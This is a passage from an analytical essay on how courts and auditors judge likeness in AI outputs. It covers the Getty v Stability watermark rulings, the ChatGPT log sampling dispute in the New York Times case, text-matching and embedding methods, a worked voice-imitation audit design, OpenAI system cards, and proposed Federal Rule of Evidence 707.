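Getty also claimed that the watermarks weakened its brand, associated it with pornography and poor pictures, and let Stability profit from its good name. These claims required Getty to show that consumers had changed their economic behaviour, or were likely to. The lack of any rate was much more damaging here, because the judge could not find that the watermarks had weakened the brand without knowing roughly how many there were.

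The evidence on pornography came from Varty's prompts about Miley Cyrus, some of which produced nude images with Getty watermarks. No real user was known to have received one. The judge reasoned that people who got such an image from an innocent prompt would probably have complained, even though people discard ordinary spoiled pictures without complaint. Stability gained no advantage from the watermarks, since they made the pictures useless.

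The judge dismissed all three claims and described her findings of infringement as "historic and extremely limited in scope". The law firm CMS's commentary, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also calls Getty's trademark success narrow.

### The appeals

On 16 December 2025, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. She saw two of its three grounds as an attempt to reopen her findings of fact about use in the UK. The third concerned the average consumer. Stability argued, among other things, that it was illogical to treat a watermark as a message about who supplied the image. The judge answered that this assumed too much analysis by the average consumer. By then Stability had retired every version of its model in the case.

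She did let Getty appeal on copyright, because no court had decided whether an AI model can be an "infringing copy". In May 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending. The appeal doesn't cover the findings on watermarks, so they will stand unless the Court of Appeal itself gives Stability permission to challenge them.

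## The search for copied text in ChatGPT conversations

The news publishers suing OpenAI in New York asked for the stored conversations of ChatGPT users, and it took them about a year and a half to get any. Getty never asked for the equivalent evidence, the 243 million images that would have shown how often people received a watermark.

The New York Times sued in December 2023. The Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the technology publisher Ziff Davis also sued. Together they assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. They object to OpenAI training its models on the articles and to ChatGPT repeating passages word for word, which engineers call regurgitation.

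The Times attached examples of copied text to its complaint. On its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the paper of manipulating prompts to force these results, which "is not how people use ChatGPT". As with Getty's prompts, such examples prove only that copying can happen. How often ordinary users get copied text matters to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, because courts ask whether the new product could replace the original. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports that defence and argues that a court should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". The best record of those conditions was the ChatGPT conversations stored on OpenAI's servers.

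### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence before trial. The publishers first requested conversation logs in mid-2024. According to the publishers' later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its logs for their articles and that the parties would have to take a sample. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

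In autumn 2025 OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. In an appeal that November, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs. *OpenAI slams court order* quotes the publishers' reply that their experts needed the outputs themselves to study how the product works and how people use it.

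OpenAI had a fair point about privacy, but under its offer the publishers would never have seen the copied passages that its search missed, so nobody could have estimated how many there were. OpenAI would also have chosen what counted as a match, much as the musicologists did when they looked for earlier songs.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample with personal details removed. On 2 December she refused to reconsider. She held that OpenAI had not shown that its users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of those details and a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Sidney Stein, the trial judge, affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT users give OpenAI what they type voluntarily, so their privacy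 interest is weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government has wiretapped.

### Twenty-four copies

According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying. OpenAI also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found in their own searches. The last column below converts each rate into a number of conversations.

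| Whose expert | Reported rate | Copies per 20 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

A count of 0.4 conversations is impossible, so at least the last two experts must have searched a larger set. PPC Land mentions 108 million conversations, which would be the 20 million plus 88 million older ones that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026. Each publisher's expert was presumably looking only for that publisher's articles, while OpenAI's expert looked for everyone's. The five rates are all tiny, but they therefore don't measure the same thing.

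The copied passages were also short, with the longest at 29 and 43 words. In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI (2026) reported that at most 0.00007 percent of conversations reproduced text from the authors' books, and that the reproduced text was typically a few dozen words long.

A small count in a large sample can still mean many cases overall. Suppose the expert had found no copies. If the true rate of copying is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is 3. For a sample of 20 million conversations, *p* is then 3 ÷ 20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million. OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations. If the total were 40 billion, a sample with no copies would still be consistent with about 6,000 copies in the full set.

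The expert found 24 copies in the 20 million conversations, which suggests about 48,000 in 40 billion. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31,000 to 71,000. A sample of 120 million with the same rate would have narrowed that to roughly 40,000 to 57,000. The long argument over sample size therefore mattered less than it seemed, because 20 million was already enough to show that word-for-word copying was rare in whatever conversations the sample represented.

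How rare copying looks also depends on the number of conversations the copies are divided by. If more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, fewer than 2,000 did. Twenty-four copies among those would be a rate of more than 1.2 percent. OpenAI's figure measures how often ChatGPT copies the publishers across all uses, including recipes and computer code, so it is better for estimating total harm. The higher figure is closer to how often ChatGPT copies them when their work comes up, so it is better for judging how well the safeguards work.

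Both sides also ran prompted tests. OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. By the same arithmetic, this rules out only rates above about 1 in 23,000, more than thirty times the rate in the logs.

### What the publishers say went wrong

The estimates above hold only if OpenAI drew the conversations at random and nothing relevant had disappeared beforehand. The publishers dispute both conditions in their motion of 9 July 2026.

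The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve logs it would otherwise have erased. Some of the deleted logs were already in the agreed sample. OpenAI replaced more than a million of these, and another 731,402 logs because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements made up 10 percent of the sample, but the two counts add up to closer to 9 percent.

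The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages before answering. These matter most to a news publisher because the model can reproduce an article it has just retrieved without having memorised it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that even the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and thinks the training was probably fair use, told the court that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

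OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, removing personal details and other material. Wang called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI supplied a cleaner version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, it still masked some of their names and web addresses, so a search for those would miss conversations that contained them.

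Other conversations could never have been in the sample. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs from software developers who use its models in their own products, and that it told the court it does not control business customers' logs. It also destroyed billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. People who ask ChatGPT for the text of a paywalled article may be more likely than others to delete the chat.

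The most serious accusation concerns what OpenAI told the court it could do. The publishers say that by June 2023 it had removed personal details from 78 million conversations for Giraffe, an internal project on regurgitation, and had tools for searching them. They learned this in April 2026 at a second deposition of OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, which Wang had ordered because Monaco was badly prepared for the first one and OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. Wang's order for the 88 million older logs came a month earlier. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied passages. The logs could show how much the models copied without the filter, but they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages.

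The public version of the motion blacks out most of what the publishers' own expert concluded about the sample, including the share of conversations with web lookups. An outsider can only test how much the replacements might matter. If 2 million of the original conversations are missing and contained copying at ten times the rate of the others, the remaining 18 million would hold about 22 copies and the missing 2 million about 24, for 46 in all. That would nearly double the rate, to 2.3 in a million, but copying of this kind would still be rare. The same calculation is impossible for web lookups without the blacked-out figures.

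OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). It described its conduct as routine for a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In May it had told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025, and it had told the court that the conversations came from the same pool as the sample.

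The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want it to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. The first request fits their complaint, because a company that lost part of a sample is in a poor position to vouch for it. The second goes much further than any rate their experts are known to have measured, at least for word-for-word copying. The publishers still want to use the sample themselves, but only to show how the product works and not as a representative set, which is consistent with their complaint.

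On 4 September, when all the parties asked for judgment without a trial, the court had not yet ruled on the motion, so the publishers sought judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs only against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and co-defendant. In October the court granted a motion in which OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without saying so. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs withdrew the study. At the start of November, Judge Stein had not decided the fair use question.

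### Matching runs of words

Comparing 20 million conversations with 10.8 million articles means 216 trillion pairs, so software has to do the first search. The usual method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and counts how many the two texts share. Take an invented sentence from a newspaper:

- **Article:** "The mayor quietly sold the old harbour to a private firm in March."
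- **Near copy:** "The mayor quietly sold the old port to a private firm in March."
- **Paraphrase:** "In March a private company bought the old harbour from the mayor, who kept the sale quiet."

The article's sentence has 13 words and therefore 11 three-word sequences. The near copy contains 8 of them, or 73 percent. Changing one word breaks three sequences. The paraphrase contains only one, "the old harbour", or 9 percent.

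Ignoring paraphrase is often right for a news report, because copyright does not protect facts. Stein held in 2025 that works are not substantially similar when they share only facts and ideas. The method is much less suitable for a novel, because someone can copy its characters and plot scene by scene without repeating three words in a row.

The publishers used this method to show that their articles were in OpenAI's training data. The Times and the Daily News papers seek judgment without trial only on articles where 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They removed quotations first, because two reporters who attend the same press conference will print the same quotes. This is like filtering out a stock chord progression before comparing songs.

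That test would be useless for conversations because it measures how much of the article was copied. The longest passage found in the logs had 43 words, which makes 41 three-word sequences. A 1,000-word article has 998, so even an exact copy of all 43 words would score only 4 percent. A better test measures what share of the answer comes from the article, or simply looks for any long run of shared words. The number of matches then depends on the minimum length. A minimum of eight words will catch proverbs and job titles, while a minimum of 50 would have missed every passage in the logs.

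Exact matching is fast enough to run while ChatGPT is writing. OpenAI screens outputs with a Bloom filter, a compact table that can check whether a sequence is on a very long list. The filter catches every sequence on the list, though it sometimes flags one that isn't. But changing one word in a listed sequence produces a different sequence, which the filter will let through.

Shared words also don't show where the words came from. If a user pastes in an article and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the answer will match the article almost perfectly, even if the model has memorised none of it. A search of only the answers would count this as regurgitation.

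### Comparing meanings

A second kind of software can recognise the paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It usually compares two lists by their cosine, the measure that David Greene's firm used for voices. The harbour sentence would score high against its paraphrase, and also against a German translation.

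Two independent reports of the harbour sale by rival newspapers would also score high, because the measure responds as strongly to shared facts, which copyright does not protect, as to shared expression. Rival reports are therefore the natural control. If an answer from ChatGPT is no closer to the Times article than a competitor's own report of the same event is, the score is not evidence of copying.

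Embeddings can also miss an exact copy. One copied sentence in a long, otherwise original answer barely changes the embedding of the whole answer, so the software has to compare short passages, which multiplies the number of comparisons. Images have a similar problem. The watermark in the picture of the Japanese temple garden covered a small part of it, so it might barely change a similarity score for the whole picture. A search for the exact words "Getty Images" would also miss the watermark, because "Images" was spelled "imaiges".

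### AI models as judges

A language model can also compare two passages and judge whether one has taken too much from the other. Unlike a count of shared words, it can be told to ignore facts and stock phrases, and it can give reasons. *CopyJudge*, which Shunchang Liu and colleagues published in 2025, applies this approach to images. Several models that can read both text and images debate whether a generated image is too close to a protected one. They follow steps that American courts use, separating ideas from expression, setting aside what anyone may use and comparing the rest. The researchers reported that the method performed comparably to the best existing measures and also provided written explanations.

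Written explanations make a verdict easier to challenge, but they may not reflect what produced it, like the reasons shoppers give in trademark surveys. A simple check is to swap the order of the two works, or reword the question, and count how often the verdict changes, though this tests only whether the verdicts are consistent, not whether they are correct.

Testing validity against court decisions, as researchers did with the forty music cases, is harder here because the model's training data probably included accounts of the famous cases. If it gets "Blurred Lines" right, it may be reproducing the verdict from that data. A fairer test would use disputes that ended after the model's training did, or pairs made for the test and rated by a panel. The model's agreement with the panel would still need to be compared with how often panel members agree with one another.

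Copying is so rare that even an accurate AI judge would raise mostly false alarms. If it caught all 24 copies in the 20 million conversations and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the others, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and only about 1 flag in 84 would be right. An AI judge is therefore more useful as a second step, after a search for shared words has cut the conversations to a few thousand. People would then read whatever the judge flags. This method will still miss every paraphrase that the word search missed.

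To measure the share of copies that the search misses, someone can plant known copies among the conversations, some exact and some lightly reworded, and count how many it finds. If it finds 60 of 100 planted copies of the kind that ChatGPT produces, the logs probably contained about 40 real copies rather than the 24 it found. The publishers could have tested OpenAI's search this way without telling OpenAI which conversations they had planted. That would have tested the hits-only offer while exposing far fewer people's chats.

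## Which methods carry over to audits of AI outputs

The search for copied text in ChatGPT conversations is the last of nine cases, or groups of cases, in which someone had to judge a likeness. Side by side, they look like this:

| Case | Question | Who judged | Compared with | Error rate known? | What weakened the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blurred Lines" | Did the writers take too much of Gaye's song? | A jury, after hearing musicologists | Gaye's song, as experts played it from sheet music | No | No unrelated songs for comparison; jurors knew about Thicke's interviews |
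| Bee Gees and Ed Sheeran | Did one song come from the other? | Judges, one of them overriding a jury | Selle: only the other song. Sheeran: earlier songs the experts found | No | The parties ran the searches and defined a match |
| Forty music cases | Do listeners and software agree with the outcomes? | 51 listeners, two algorithms | The outcomes | Yes, but only against the outcomes | Researchers fitted the cut-offs to the same cases |
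| Eveready and Squirt | Do buyers think one company makes both products? | Shoppers, then judges | No control group | No | Guessing and disputed counting of answers |
| Midler and Waits | Did people think the real singer was performing? | Juries | The singers' recordings | No | Only listeners who were fooled came forward |
| Voiceprints | Is it the same speaker? | Trained examiners | A sample of the suspect's voice | Only from tests on students | Real cases differ from the tests |
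| Sky and NotebookLM | Is the voice like this person's, and did it come from them? | Speaker-recognition software | About 600 actresses; four NPR hosts | No | Nobody calibrated the scores on known clones |
| Getty watermarks | Did British users receive the watermarks, and would they be misled? | One judge | Getty's trademarks | No | Skewed prompts; nobody sampled the stored images |
| ChatGPT conversations | How often does ChatGPT repeat articles? | Text-matching software | The publishers' articles | The rate of copying, but not the share missed | Deleted conversations; paraphrase |

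No court in these cases knew how often its method gave the wrong answer. The appeals court that defended voiceprints in 1978 came closest to knowing. The side that wanted a particular answer usually chose the comparison, except mainly when researchers with no client in the dispute did so, such as those who retested the forty music cases.

The cases differ most in whether there is any ground truth. There is a correct answer to who made a phone call, but not to whether a tattoo has too much of a photograph's "feel".

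In an imitation case, the harm is that listeners mistake the imitator for the real singer, whereas in a criminal case a listener's mistake could lead to an innocent person's conviction. Ordinary listeners can therefore be the right people to ask about a soundalike singer but a poor choice for identifying a phone caller.

### Seven methods, ranked

This ranking favours methods that measure an imitation harm directly and that outsiders can check.

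1. Controlled surveys come first, because in disputes over brands and voices they count the mistakes that do the harm. Surveys fail when respondents don't know the original, and a control doesn't remove every slant in the wording, as the brain-scan study of product packaging found.
2. Random sampling of real use is the only method that shows how often ordinary users receive an imitation. It ranks second because only the developer can draw the sample, and a developer may already have deleted part of what the sample should contain.
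3. Calibrated scores with foils are fast enough to compare one voice with thousands of people, and they come with a stated strength. They rank below surveys because software that tells speakers apart well can still be a poor guide to what listeners hear.
4. Searches for how common a feature is rank in the middle. They change how much a likeness should count, as they would have for the matching notes in the Bee Gees case, but they can't establish imitation by themselves.
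5. Realistic prompting is the only way to test outputs before a product has users. It gives a rate only if the auditor draws the prompts at random from what people really type.
6. Expert dissection is necessary in copyright disputes, where someone has to separate protected material from what anyone may use. It ranks low because courts have admitted musicologists without learning how often they are wrong. An auditor could improve it by first testing the experts on pairs of songs with a known amount of copying.
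7. Unaided impression comes last as a verdict, though most complaints start with one. The friend who recognised Yin's cloned voice was right and Hedwig's friends were wrong, and nothing in their reactions would have told an outsider whom to believe. One listener's remark is a good reason to begin an audit.

The ranking of methods depends on the question. For copied text, random sampling ranks first and surveys rank near the bottom, because software can find a shared run of 40 words without asking anyone's opinion. If the question is whether a developer cloned a particular person, calibrated scores are more useful than surveys, and the developer's records are better than either.

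### An audit of one synthetic voice

Suppose a radio presenter complains that an AI assistant's voice copies hers. The auditor first writes down the question, which is whether people who know her voice mistake the assistant for her more often than they mistake a similar voice for her. The question doesn't cover whether the company trained on her broadcasts or whether any law protects her. The auditor also writes down what result will count as a failure, and gives both to an outsider before anyone hears a recording. In this example, net confusion is the rate at which listeners mistake the assistant for her minus the rate for the similar voice, and the assistant fails if the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval is above 10 percentage points. Another auditor could defend a threshold of 5 or 15.

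The auditor then needs 300 people who know the presenter's voice. To find them, the auditor asks people which of eight radio programmes they have heard in the past month, and excludes anyone who ticks the one that is invented. Listeners later try to pick out her real voice from those of six presenters, which shows how many of them know it as well as they claimed. They also say whether they had heard of the complaint. The auditor must leave both checks until the end of the interview because they would reveal the purpose of the test.

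A computer assigns 150 people at random to the assistant's voice and 150 to a control. The control is another synthetic voice of the same sex, apparent age, accent and speed, reading the same forty-second script about a subject the presenter never covers. The two voices should also sound equally lifelike, because if the control sounds like a robot, few people will name a real person and the net figure will be too high. A pilot in which 50 other people rate how natural each voice sounds would show whether they match, and the auditor should publish the pilot too.

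Every listener answers the same open question, "Who is speaking?", and may answer "nobody" or "don't know". Listeners then explain why they think so and say how sure they are. Two coders who don't know which voice each person heard sort the answers, following a rule written beforehand for replies such as "that woman from the breakfast show". The two sides in the Ever-Ready case had not agreed on such a rule.

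Suppose 41 of the 150 people who hear the assistant name the presenter (27 percent), as do 9 of the 150 who hear the control (6 percent). Those nine may have named her because the screening question had just reminded them of her programme, the kind of error the control is meant to measure. Net confusion is 21 points, with an interval of about 13 to 29. The voice fails because the interval's lower end, 13, is above the threshold of 10. It would have passed with a threshold of 15, which the auditor should also report.

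If the voice passed, the auditor could report only that the test had not shown enough confusion to fail it, because an audit of this size would fail a voice whose true figure was 15 points only about one time in four. With 600 people in each group, it would fail that voice about three times in four.

The survey can't show whether the voice came from the presenter, since an actor who sounds like her would produce the same result. To test for cloning, the auditor compares the assistant with her broadcasts using speaker-recognition software, and calibrates the score on known clones and natural soundalikes. If the score is 20 times as common among the clones as among the soundalikes, someone who had put the chance of cloning at 10 percent should raise that estimate to about 69 percent.

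Last, the auditor checks how rare the likeness is by comparing the assistant's voice with those of 1,000 other female presenters and counting how many score at least as high as the complainant. If 150 do, she has a common type of voice. If only four do, the likeness is unusual, and the auditor can play recordings of those four to listeners alongside hers. If listeners find two of the four just as close to the assistant, the likeness isn't specific to her. The auditor shouldn't multiply the ratio of 20 by a rarity figure, because the soundalike pairs already reflect how common such voices are.

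High net confusion in the survey with a low score would suggest that the company hired an actor with her manner, while low net confusion with a high score would fit a clone that few people recognise.

### Screening against thousands of people

An auditor may also want to check, before anyone complains, whether a new voice resembles anyone else's. If the auditor compares it with the voices of 10,000 well-known people, using software that wrongly matches two different speakers 0.1 percent of the time, the expected number of false matches is about 10, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. Even if the voice does imitate one of the 10,000 and the software detects 90 percent of imitations, only about one match in twelve will be correct.

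The number of false alarms grows with the number of comparisons. An assistant with 50 voices would produce about 500 false alarms. A million songs from a music generator, each compared with 10,000 singers, would produce about 10 million false alarms.

A stricter cut-off helps, but it misses more real imitations and is hard to verify. To expect only one false alarm in every ten voices screened, the auditor needs a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 300,000 comparisons between different people with no false matches. Recordings of 800 speakers would supply enough pairs, but many pairs would share a speaker, so they would be weaker evidence than 300,000 unrelated pairs.

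Searching only among people of the same sex, age and accent might shrink the list from 10,000 to 500, but false matches would fall by a smaller proportion because they are more frequent among similar people. If the rate in that group were 1 percent, the auditor would still get about five false matches.

The workable approach is to treat a flag as a reason for a second test. Ten listeners could judge each flagged pair, and only pairs that most of them hear as one person would go on to a full survey. In Tang and Groh's study, most listeners heard one speaker in 11 percent of the pairs that came from two different people. At that rate the panel would clear about nine of the ten false alarms, but it would probably clear fewer here because the software has picked out the most similar pairs. Some of the remaining flags will be false only in the sense that the company never copied those people.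 Their own audiences may still mistake the assistant for them, which is also an imitation harm.

### Objections and replies

An experiment can show that 27 percent of one group and 6 percent of another named the presenter, but whether that 21-point difference makes the output too close is a value judgement. An auditor can publish the measurement separately from any such judgement, so that a court or regulator can apply its own threshold. Copyright is harder because the law must first settle which notes or words anyone owns. A copyright auditor can report the likeness under two or three stated definitions of what is protected, but should not declare that an output infringes.

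Surveys are also slow and costly. A developer couldn't recruit 300 listeners for every song its system generates, but it needs to do so only for outputs that software or complaints have singled out. Online listening tests can also be large, as Tang and Groh's was. Finding listeners who know an obscure person is harder. A working voice actor might have only 50 regular clients. If 20 of them heard the disputed voice and tried to pick its owner from six well-matched actors, about three would be right by guessing. Twelve correct answers would be very unlikely by chance, so a small test can be convincing when the likeness is strong.

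The objection that the audited company pays the auditor is harder to answer. Parties also pay their experts in court, but the other side can question them there, which doesn't happen in a private audit. An outsider can provide some of that scrutiny by choosing the control and drawing the sample, and the auditor can release the recordings and answers so that critics can rerun the analysis. Complainants should also disclose their funding, as the dispute over the plaintiffs' study in the New York case suggests. A company could still commission several audits and publish only the best one, so it should have to announce each audit before the results are in.

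Finally, models change after the test. Stability had retired every version of Stable Diffusion in the Getty case by the end of 2025. OpenAI's safety report on its first GPT-Live voice models dates from July 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a report on GPT-Live-1.1. Auditors should therefore keep the script, control and foils and repeat the audit on each new version with fresh listeners. They also need to recalibrate the software when the method of generating voices changes. Developers could help by keeping old versions available to researchers, who can't check an audit of a model that no longer runs.

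### What OpenAI's published tests cover

OpenAI's safety reports, called system cards, show what a large developer chooses to test and publish about imitation. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorised voice generation and copyrighted content among the risks OpenAI evaluated in 2024. Checking that the model uses only approved voices would not have addressed Scarlett Johansson's complaint, because the voice she objected to, Sky, was an approved one.

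OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports scores in eight categories, including self-harm, hate and personal data, but none for imitation. Testers inside and outside the company tried impersonation and speaker identification. OpenAI concluded that the models were "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, and concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content. It did not report the number of attempts or a rate. The score for illicit behaviour, on prompts from real users, rose from 0.74 for the older voice model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1. Without such figures for impersonation, readers can't tell whether a later version is better or worse in that respect.

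The scores also don't reflect what ordinary users encounter, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its earlier voice models handled badly. But some test prompts were recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and OpenAI says its monitoring lets it measure how common a problem is. The company therefore seems able to draw a random sample and publish how often imitation occurs.

OpenAI relied mainly on blocking for its video generator. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version would not generate public figures from a text prompt, and it allowed other real people only with their consent, given through a feature called cameo. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes likeness as covering both appearance and voice.

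The only published Sora 2 score that involves likeness is for sexual content. The filters blocked 98.4 percent of the unsafe videos in that category and left 97.6 percent of the harmless ones alone. Reporting both figures is good practice, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent on the first. OpenAI published neither figure for its rule against depicting public figures. To do so, it would have to solve the threshold problem of deciding how closely a face must resemble a celebrity's to count.

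OpenAI warned in *ChatGPT Images 2.5* that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, and described filters on both prompts and images. Such filters are much better suited to stopping users who set out to make a fake than to catching a likeness that nobody requested, such as the watermark on the Japanese temple garden or a default voice that reminds people of a radio host.

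### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

In US federal court, the judge screens a similarity score under Rule 702 if an expert uses it, but it is unclear whether the rule applies if a party offers the score through someone who merely ran the program. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) uses a program that measures how alike two works of art are as its example of AI evidence that might be unreliable in hidden ways. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules.

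The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The first version would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to any "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments (UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026)).

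Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever accept AI output without an expert to explain it.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. In a draft note, the committee listed what judges should usually consider:

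- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has had enough information about how it works

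This rule would also be a good checklist for an audit. The scores that David Greene's firm produced would do badly on it. But it would not apply to Greene's case, which is now in a California state court.

The committee also wrote that judges should usually reject the output of a system whose results nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely errs. Judges have not always required as much of human experts, including Mariah Carey's musicologist.

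The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. Someone who claims that a recording is an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The committee is not rushing to adopt the rule, partly because few judges have encountered the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, though that count excludes any fakes that nobody questioned.

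At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images (Brinsa 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a claim of fabrication. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what people can see or hear in the item, and the rest concern the file's history and the facts around it. The casting records in the Sky dispute were useful evidence of this second type.

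The committee wanted to hear from technology experts before seeking more comments on the redrafted Rule 707, and in June its parent committee agreed to wait. By then, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. If they shelve it, a party who wants a federal judge to scrutinise a similarity score offered without an expert will have to argue that Rule 702 already covers it.
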